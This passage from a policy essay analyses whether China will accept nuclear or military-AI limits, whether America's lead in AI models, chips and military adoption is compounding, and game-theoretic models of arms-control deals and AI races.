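A month later, at Shenzhen, Xi did agree to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that he did not repeat the usual Chinese condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. That might be a small opening, or it might be politeness from the host of a summit. The declaration contained no steps towards limits. Reuters noted that it also had no timetable, and quoted Putin as saying that it set no ambitious goals. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister,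 Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for saying that formal two-way or three-way talks would begin (Kommersant, 2026).

China's behaviour fits Rust's forecast fairly well, since a stronger China has agreed to discuss risks but not numbers. But Trump had been pressing for the meeting for more than a year, and Xi may have agreed to a dialogue mainly to please him.

### Waiting for parity, or not interested

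Mao's phrase "at this stage" suggests that China could join later. When it would do so depends heavily on what it means by equality. The table shows how long China would take to reach two possible thresholds if it added 100 warheads a year, which is faster than its recent pace. The last row shows another threshold, which has no number.

| What equality might mean | American figure | Chinese figure | When China would get there |
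|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total stockpiles | about 3,700 | about 620 | about 2057 |
| A total stockpile as large as the old New START limit on deployed warheads | 1,550 | about 620 | about 2036 |
| Confidence that enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back | none | none | perhaps already, or never if American missile defences keep improving |

Zhang thinks that Beijing wants the last of these and that China cannot match the American arsenal. Working from Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against the country its leaders saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could hit back at Soviet cities, it stopped building and producing material for warheads. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary and decided that the old force was too small to survive an American strike and get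 past American missile defences.

If this is right, China might again stop building once it feels safe, without a treaty. It would not need parity and might not want talks. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, takes a similar view of the build-up and thinks it could steady relations by encouraging caution in both capitals. Goldstein also thinks the remaining American superiority is expensive and worthless because the two countries can already devastate each other.

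The silos are a problem for this explanation, because an enemy can find them more easily than trucks or submarines. Zhao argues that silos are a poor response to missile defences, and that China did not greatly expand its forces when Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 or when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and still do not understand its military purpose. Zhao concludes that the motive is mainly political. Xi believes that a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China as a power it has to live with.

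Zhang attributes China's missile buildup to American weapons, while Zhao attributes it to American hostility. Neither account gives much support to the idea of frightening Beijing into negotiating, because in both China responded by building more missiles, and no talks on limits followed.

### The case that China does not want limits

Other writers think it is a mistake to look for the point at which China will be satisfied. The Heritage paper argues that rising powers have usually sought an advantage and have settled for parity only when they could not get one. Its examples are imperial Germany, which challenged the British navy, and the Soviet Union, which decided after the Cuban missile crisis that it could no longer tolerate American superiority.

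The paper also makes an economic argument. At its peak in about 1975, the Soviet economy was 45% to 58% the size of the American one, and the arms race helped exhaust it. China's economy is about 70% the size of America's. If the Soviet Union accepted limits because it was running out of money, China may not have to. The paper considers it close to naive to expect China to stop producing warheads once it reaches parity.

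Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, find it unsurprising that Xi has no interest in arms control during such an expansion. A government that expects to be much stronger in ten years has a reason not to freeze its position now. William Alberque, who used to run NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, told Cook (2026), in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, that there was "no real chance of China entering into arms control". Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, suspects that Beijing promises talks, or threatens to leave them, to get changes in American policy. China's withdrawal from talks in response to arms sales to Taiwan fits that description.

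If Trachtenberg is right that the two countries' aims are opposed, no amount of Chinese strength can help.

This is a strong case against expecting a cap soon, but a weaker account of what China ultimately wants. The 2024 Heritage paper relied on China building 100 warheads a year and questioned why it would ever stop. About 18 months later, the Pentagon was reporting a slowdown. That could be a temporary production problem, but it does not look like a sprint for superiority.

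Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that when he asks China to stop building warheads, it asks whether he will cut the American arsenal by 2,000. If his account is accurate and both sides followed through, the United States would have about 1,700 warheads to China's 620, or 2.7 for each Chinese one. Japan got better terms in 1922, when the ratio was less than 1.7 to one. China would not offer this if it were determined to wait for parity, though it might if it wanted no limits and was sure that Trump would refuse. He did say the cut would be hard for him to make.

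On balance, the record suggests that China wants a force it can rely on and cares little about whether it also gets a treaty. Growing strength may be making China more relaxed about discussing risks, but there is little evidence so far that it is making China want limits.

American policy could also make parity impossible. Lowther and Cimbala want the United States to match Russia and China combined. If Russia and China each insisted on equality with the United States, no agreement could satisfy all three, because the United States would want an arsenal twice the size of either of theirs.

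### Parity in something nobody can count

The naval negotiators of 1922 could look up battleships in published registers, and by 1969 governments could count missile silos by satellite. Experts still disagree about how large China's nuclear arsenal will become. Forecasts for 2035 collected by The Hill range from 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon projected in 2022, to one analyst's 7,000.

Military AI has no single unit of measure. A general could compare the two countries' chips, the test scores of their best models, the number of autonomous drones in service, or how many military units use AI in exercises, and each measure could give a different answer about who leads. Suppose, with invented scores, that the United States gets 100 for its models and 60 for its drones, while China gets 70 and 100. An American official who gives models 80% of the weight and drones 20% will put the United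 States ahead by 92 to 76. A Chinese official who reverses those weights will put China ahead by 94 to 68. Each will see their own country as the leader, with the most to lose from a cap.

Now suppose that each official worries mostly about what the other side does best. Each will conclude that their own country is behind and needs time to catch up, so again neither government wants a freeze, even though the forces are the same. Parity leads countries to negotiate only if both believe in it at the same time, and there may be no agreed measurement to convince them.

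Any balance they did recognise might also be brief. SALT took two and a half years from its opening session to its first agreements, and the missiles changed little in that time, apart from the addition of multiple warheads, which the negotiators left out. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that AI may advance while diplomats are still talking. They add that governments ran the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. Nixon could decide how many missiles to build, but Trump and Xi can only influence when a company produces a better AI model. Near-equality also may not calm either side, since in at least one formal model it makes racing more likely.

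The bargain over Pacific bases, in which the United States and Japan each gave up something different that worried the other, suggests a way to agree without first settling who is ahead. In a similar deal on AI, Washington might promise not to use it to track China's mobile nuclear missiles, and Beijing might accept limits on swarms of armed drones. Each would be restricting something it is, or may become, good at. But China would struggle to verify the American promise, because it could not see what American analysts were doing with their satellite pictures the way anyone could see whether the United States was fortifying Guam.

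The multiple-warhead case probably applies to AI better than the parity cases do, because it does not depend on counting weapons. A leading country that keeps its best new weapon out of the talks should plan for its rival to get one too, which took about five years in the 1970s. An American official could reply that by the time China copies today's military AI, the United States will have something better. That would be a good answer if the American lead grows over time.

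## Whether a lead in military AI grows or fades

Whether the United States can stay ahead of a China that copies its military AI depends partly on what it is ahead in. "The American lead" could mean any of four things:

- frontier models, the most capable general AI systems
- computing power, the chips and data centres that train and run those models
- military adoption, or how widely and how well the armed forces use AI
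- drones and other hardware that AI can guide

The United States is clearly ahead in the first two and probably in the third, while China makes far more small drones. Dodge and Hochberg's case for refusing limits rests mainly on the US leads in models and computing power. It is strongest if those leads compound, meaning that being ahead helps a country get further ahead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

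The best publicly released Chinese models are probably three to seven months behind the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the leading closed models' earlier scores. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

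The gap may be a little longer in hacking, which matters more to armed forces than most of what the general tests cover. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute cites its July estimate that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it found that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and neither could complete the hardest one.

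Other measurements of the US-China AI gap seem to differ. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), American companies held all of the top ten places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January.

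Some of that change came from revisions to the test. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must carry out by itself, and Chinese models do worse on both. But the gap also widened from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month because new American models raised the top score by 7 points, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Two models that can both answer nearly everything on an old test will look almost equal, even when one is much better at harder work.

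A gap in points can also be large while the gap in months is small. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July in a British and American study of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. That same month, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Both findings can be true because American models had improved enormously at hacking that spring.

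These figures compare only models that outsiders can test. American companies also use stronger models internally, so the gap between American and Chinese laboratories may be wider.

### Chips and data centres

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) put that at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

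Horinger is growing quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

China's main problem is making enough good chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times Huawei's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese factories produce more. But over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's total computing output is roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will still be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output.

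China's computing power depends on more than Huawei's output, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's cost. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using computing power unless cloud companies must identify their customers. The article expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate.

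### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest argument that the model lead will compound is that AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

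*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

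Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out what a doubling would imply. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes like this:

1. A model gets better through more computing power and through better methods. If methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
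2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work has sped up, the work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. After several months they need a still larger boost to keep the same pace, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold boost. If Cotra is right, each better model makes the next one arrive sooner. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

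Anthropic may instead have had the same kind of one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year or so earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models trained to reason through problems. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. If each company doubles its pace once, the leader moves faster for a while, but its lead does not keep reinforcing itself.

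METR's researchers saw data that nostalgebraist did not, so their judgement about the cause deserves some weight. The public evidence can't settle the matter.

OpenAI's data have a similar problem. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training. In another METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

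gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane reason. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up human research at once. On this account, much of the jump is catching up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things such as write code. It is therefore an incomplete guide to what a model can do for a soldier or an analyst.

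METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with a Chinese company. Chinese researchers also have AI assistants, which are only a few months behind. The Americans' bigger advantage may be the number of assistants they can run. Huxiu reports that an average OpenAI researcher now uses 5.7 working days of AI agents' time every day, up from half a day. A Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips would struggle to match that, even with an equally good model.

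### Money and combat data

Revenue can also widen a lead. A company with a better model attracts more customers, spends their money on more chips and trains an even better model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

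Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total speeds up even if neither company does. But the sums are large, with Cloutier and colleagues putting Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in August.

Chinese companies used to compete on price, but that seems to be getting harder. In the ranking Huxiu describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. The Chinese state could fund more data centres even without revenue from customers, but it cannot easily get chips that suppliers refuse to sell to it.

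A military lead could also compound through combat data. After a strike based on a targeting system's prediction, someone records whether the prediction was right, and thousands of these records are useful for training the next version. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, had collected two million hours of drone footage that could train AI. The United States has fought twice this year, while China has not fought a major war since 1979.

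This advantage is easy to exaggerate. A system trained on pictures of armoured vehicles in a Ukrainian field will not learn much about ships at sea, and an enemy changes its methods once it has lost enough equipment, so older data becomes less useful. An armed force also has to record its mistakes. The false report about the Chinese ship this spring would be a valuable training example only if someone kept the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer and the correction.

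### How a follower catches up

Chinese laboratories probably gain little from downloading American open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are already Chinese. Raschka found that Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. But publishing weights lets Chinese companies build on one another's work and lets the Chinese army use the results without asking permission. AISI warns that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that its maker can't recall it.

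Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is more useful to a follower than to the leader. A laboratory asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. This works only while the leader sells access, and American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that this crackdown and the chip controls could both contribute to Chinese models ending up as much as nine months behind.

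Theft could close the gap overnight, since a trained model is a file that can be copied. The thief would still need enough chips to run it and would have to steal the next model too. Outsiders would probably not hear about a successful theft.

Falling costs help every country that trails the leader. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a military task, such as picking out radar vehicles in satellite pictures, needs a fixed level of ability. A country with a fourteenth of its rival's computing power, roughly Horinger's share of Colossus 2's, could do the task on the same scale about a year later. The leader's advantage lasts only in tasks where more ability is always useful, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software.

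These forces may settle into a balance in which the lead neither vanishes nor grows for ever. Suppose the leader gains 3 points of capability a month. The follower gains 1 point by its own efforts and also copies a quarter of the remaining gap. The gap stops changing when the amount copied equals the difference in their own efforts:

0.25 × gap = 3 − 1, so the gap settles at 8 points

If AI doubles the leader's pace from 3 to 6 points a month while the follower's own pace stays at 1, the gap widens from 8 points to 20 and then stops growing. But the follower's lag in time barely changes, rising from 2.7 months (8 divided by 3) to 3.3 months (20 divided by 6).

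The numbers are invented, but the pattern looks similar to the evidence from late 2026, when the gap grew rapidly in points but stayed fairly steady in months. The example also shows that a lead could start compounding properly if the leader's pace kept rising or the follower lost the ability to copy.

### From a better model to a better army

The Pentagon's slow security approvals could erase a lead of a few months in AI models. Suppose an American company releases a model on 1 January, and a Chinese company matches it 93 days later, on 4 April. If an American military unit waits six months for approval, it gets its model in July. A Chinese unit that needed only one month would have had an equally good model since May.

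This is the best argument for Hegseth's 30-day rule, whatever the rule's other faults. But the Chinese army has its own approvals and bureaucracy, and no public figure exists for how long its approvals take. If they are as slow as American approvals, the United States keeps its three-month lead.

American forces have used frontier models in both of this year's campaigns. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although its exact role is not public. Central Command also used Claude to rank targets in Iran, which is strong evidence that American commanders can use a frontier model on a large scale under pressure, something China has not had to do.

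It is much weaker evidence that AI made the campaigns more successful. The number of targets on a list does not show how many were correct, or how many a staff without AI would have found. Both opponents were far weaker than the United States, which would very likely have dominated the air without AI. The same system might help much less against China, which could attack the data links and data centres that the models depend on.

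The American advantage looks most doubtful in testing and training, given the Pentagon's missed deadline and understaffed oversight office. A unit that receives a better model every month but never learns where the model fails could even become less effective.

The best public evidence on China comes from what its military tries to buy. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University, describes a rapid push to bring AI into the Chinese military. The article draws on a Georgetown study of thousands of requests for proposals that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Ben's Bites' *Chinese military procurement documents show the PLA's efforts to use AI* lists piloting drones, cyberattacks, decision-making and disinformation among the intended uses.

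A separate Georgetown study covered 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years. Bresnick and McFaul argue in CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025) that China is quickly turning civilian innovation into military capability. If so, Chinese companies' progress should reach the military without a long delay.

Bresnick's emphasis has changed. The earlier article, CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), stressed the significant challenges remaining. It drew on Georgetown research that included dozens of Chinese journal articles about AI and warfare. The later work relies on purchases rather than on what Chinese experts write. That difference may explain some of the change in tone, and real progress may explain the rest.

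Purchasing records are evidence that a unit wants a system or has found a supplier, but the system may still fail, or sit in a warehouse because nobody has trained with it. The records also stop in December 2024, well before the current Chinese models appeared, and presumably omit the most secret programmes.

### Numbers of drones

A lead in AI models may matter least in small drones. Frontier models run in data centres, and a cheap drone can carry only a small chip, so it must either use a much smaller model or depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Falling costs also help followers most with small models.

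China's advantage is in numbers, which can matter more than quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. If China had three times as many drones, each American drone would have to be nine times as effective to match them. If the drones instead fought one on one, each American drone would have to be only three times as effective.

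Suppose better AI raised the share of American drones that hit their targets from 30% to 60%. That would double their quality, which is too little in either case. Real battles are messier, and a country can also shoot drones down, jam them or bomb their launch sites. But an American official who counts on better software to make up for fewer drones is relying on a large improvement in the software.

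A manufacturing lead can also compound, because manufacturers usually learn to make drones more cheaply as they make more of them, and lower prices bring more orders. This would favor China.

### Which leads are compounding

| Lead | Who is ahead in late 2026 | Is it compounding? | What nobody has measured in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, by roughly three to seven months | Perhaps. American progress has sped up, but the lag in months has not clearly grown | How much AI speeds up research at a Chinese company |
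| Computing power | United States, by a very large factor | Partly, through revenue. Huawei may halve Nvidia's advantage in output by 2028 | China's total, including smuggled and rented chips |
| Military adoption | Probably the United States | Possibly, through combat experience, but there is no good evidence yet | How long each force takes to get a new model to a trained unit, and how often the model is wrong |
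| Small drones | China, in manufacturing | Possibly, in China's favour | How many armed drones each side has and how well they work under jamming |

The case that a lead compounds is strongest for frontier models, but even there it depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. An assessment like METR's at Moonshot or DeepSeek would help a great deal in establishing whether AI is speeding up Chinese research just as much. If it were, the American acceleration would not show that the lead is growing.

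The link between model quality and performance in combat is the least understood. The Pentagon could study it without China's help by giving the same exercise to two similar headquarters, one with the newest model and one with a model four months older, and comparing their errors as well as their speed. If the headquarters with the older model did nearly as well, a lead of three or four months would matter little on the battlefield, even if the newer model scored much higher on benchmarks.

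## How a growing lead changes the value of an agreement, and what the leader can do

If the American lead in military AI is growing, the United States loses more than its current lead when a limit stops it today, because it also gives up the larger lead it would have had later. A simple example, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how much this matters.

### A ten-point lead

Suppose the United States is 10 points ahead of China in some military AI capability. Each point of lead is worth +1 to the United States and −1 to China. The two governments are considering an agreement that would freeze the lead for five years. It would also prevent accidents, such as a false alarm or a misidentified ship, and avoiding these is worth +10 to each country.

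Let L be the lead that both sides expect in year five if they don't agree. (L here means the lead, not the loss from Chinese cheating.)

- The United States gets 10 + 10 = 20 from the agreement and L without it, so it signs if L is below 20.
- China gets −10 + 10 = 0 from the agreement and −L without it, so it signs if L is above 0.

| What happens to the lead without a deal | L | United States | China |
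|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 30% a year | 37 | refuses | signs |
| Grows about 15% a year | 20 | indifferent | signs |
| Stays the same | 10 | signs | signs |
| Shrinks 20% a year | 3.3 | signs | signs |
| China overtakes and ends up 5 points ahead | −5 | signs | refuses |

Dodge and Hochberg's case for refusing limits resembles the top row. People who expect a leader to negotiate once it is losing its lead have something like the fourth row in mind, and the bottom row represents the Chinese worry about a freeze. These people disagree partly about whether arms control works, but also about what will happen to L.

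They also disagree about accidents. If the agreement cut each side's accident risk by 30 points instead of 10, the United States would sign at any L below 40, even if the lead grew 30% a year.

### A deal does not have to freeze today's lead

The agreement could instead let the lead reach some other level, F, by year five. The United States then gains if F + 10 is more than L, and China gains if F is less than L + 10. So both gain whenever F is within 10 points of L. If L is 37, both gain from any F between 27 and 47.

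This works because the lead only moves value from one side to the other, while avoiding accidents adds 20 points to their combined value wherever they set F. A fast-growing lead rules out a freeze but not, by itself, other agreements.

A conduct rule that does not change the lead, so that F equals L, gives each side 10 points. This is why narrow agreements can benefit both sides. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement would pass the test if it reduces neither side's capability. In practice, a rule strict enough to prevent many accidents would probably slow the leader a little. In the example, the United States could lose up to 10 points of lead this way before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

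The two governments would still argue over F, since China would want 27 and the United States 47. That could delay a deal for a long time, especially if the terms would last for years. But a government that refuses every possible F must have another reason for refusing.

One reason could be that the two sides forecast the lead differently. Suppose American officials expect it to grow to 37, while Chinese officials expect it to stay at 10. The Americans will accept no F below 27 and the Chinese will accept none above 20, so no F suits both. In this example, a deal is possible only if the American forecast is less than 20 points above the Chinese one.

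Such a disagreement could easily arise and would be hard to settle. The gap between American and Chinese models has recently grown when measured in points, but not clearly when measured in months, so officials on each side can find a measure that supports their own forecast. The best evidence, such as the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report, is secret. An American negotiator who shared it to persuade China that the lead will grow would probably also help China catch up.

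### What a point of lead is worth

The example assumes that every point the United States gains hurts China by the same amount. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether governments think this way. Structural realists assume that states care largely about their gains relative to other states, while neoliberal institutionalists assume they care mainly about their own gains.

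In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the political scientist Robert Powell traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face instead of building it into their preferences. If the losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, a rival can use what it gains from cooperation to attack later, so cooperation breaks down. If the losses would be very high, the same two governments can cooperate, because neither can do much with a relative gain.

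Duncan Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model left out other reasons for governments to be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal's result gives little reason for optimism about advanced AI anyway, because only two powers lead the field.

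Powell's argument can be added to the example by making each point of lead worth v instead of 1. The United States then accepts a freeze if L is below 10 + 10/v. If v is one third, the limit is 40, so the United States signs even though it expects a lead of 37.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another, which is a reason to think v is low. A strike to disarm China would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, with no realistic way to test the whole plan, and China could keep adding decoys. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's,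 but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

This argument is persuasive about national survival but less reassuring about smaller stakes, over which neither side would readily risk nuclear war. Fearon accepts that better targeting and cyber operations could help a country take or hold limited territory. The value of a point therefore depends on what the two countries might fight over, and could be high in a regional war even if AI never threatens either capital.

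### Promises by a country that expects to be stronger

Fearon is also the scholar most associated with the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after the balance of power shifts.

Suppose the two countries agree to let the US lead grow to 30 points and no further. China gets −30 + 10 = −20, much better than the −37 it expects without a deal. But when the lead reaches 30, the United States could keep extending it. Suppose China would then end up 42 points behind, because it had spent five years holding back.

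Suppose China could act at the start, for instance by sabotaging American data centres, and that the resulting conflict would be worth −30 to each country. China would prefer a deal that Washington keeps. But if China puts the chance that Washington will break its promise above about 45%, acting at the start looks better, even if neither side misunderstands anything. Both countries would then be far worse off than under the deal.

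In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could make such a promise believable if it expected AI to make it much more powerful. They describe two main difficulties. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a far stronger and richer country, and the people in charge may change, or change their minds, as domination starts to look achievable. Leaders usually commit themselves by making promises in public, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to benefit.

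The surest remedy would be to make the feared action difficult or impossible, but Patell and Guest think the most effective ways to do this depend on technology that does not exist yet. They are more hopeful about cases where China is uncertain whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States will get that power, and whether it would use it to destroy a rival. Modest reassurance might then be enough to make war look like the worse choice.

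The commitment problem is probably milder for most military AI than in the hardest case. China could survive a US violation of a rule on autonomous ships and respond to it, so it does not need to be sure that Washington will keep the rule forever. It needs much more confidence before it accepts a limit that would leave it permanently behind.

A growing lead can also tempt the leader to ask for more. Powell (1996) linked the probability of war to the mismatch between states' shares of the benefits and their shares of power. With a 37-point lead, the United States might demand concessions that it wouldn't seek with a 10-point lead, and Chinese officials can foresee that too.

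### Why rivals may race when they are nearly equal

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different conclusion about leads. They model two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, by which they mean AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. (The Trump administration's "Super Intelligence" is a much broader term.) Their model has four variables:

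- the capability gap between the two states
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if coming second safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control of the technology, which both states would suffer, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to predict the winner from the capability gap

A state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe but moves more slowly. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% risk of losing control. The 15% figure is the researchers' judgement, based on surveys of AI experts. In one survey, 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

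Depending on the four variables, the model produces one of four outcomes:

1. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
2. In "Preemption", both race.
3. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
4. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Racing is tempting near equality because a small burst of speed can decide who wins. When the winner gets everything and uncertainty is low, two equal states each start with a 50% chance of winning. By the paper's formulas, if one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82% and the other's falls to 18%. A leader that already has an 88% chance can raise it only to 97% by racing while its rival pauses.

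The table shows how bad a loss of control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before each state prefers to pause.

| | Equal rivals | Leader with an 88% chance | Follower with a 12% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | above 1.6 | at any cost | above 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the other races | above 8.9 | above 1.4 | above 16.4 |

Two equal rivals can therefore get stuck in a race unless losing control is almost nine times as bad as winning is good. With the wider gap, a race between them is stable only if losing control is at most 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. However, under the formulas, racing is the *only* stable outcome over the widest range of these ratios when one side is modestly ahead, because the follower will then race even if the leader pauses.

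In this model, a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because a leader far ahead in a race to a single finish line can slow down and still expect to win. The leader in the ten-point example refuses to pause because its military lead is still growing, and freezing it at 10 would mean giving up the 27 points it expected to add.

Competition in military AI mostly has no end point. After improving their targeting software this year, rivals compete over next year's, so the ten-point example is probably a better guide to a cap. The 15% risk doesn't apply to military AI either, because the surveys were about far more powerful AI. If racing carried a risk of only 1%, equal rivals would agree to pause together only if the cost were at least about 3.8, rather than 1.6, even though the model also reduces the speed gained by racing.

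The importance of a cost that both sides share does carry over. An AI error that started a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both countries, and neither would gain much by automating the launch decision first. The incentives in the model would therefore favour restraint on nuclear launch, which is the subject on which Biden and Xi did agree. In a conventional war, a targeting system's errors mostly harm the people it hits, while the country using the system gets the advantage, so the incentives would favour racing.

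Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Some of their evidence is already weak, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

A Dutch minister compared governments' refusal to limit military AI to a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back from developing it as long as the other does.

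In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11%, which is why they think imperfect verification could be enough.

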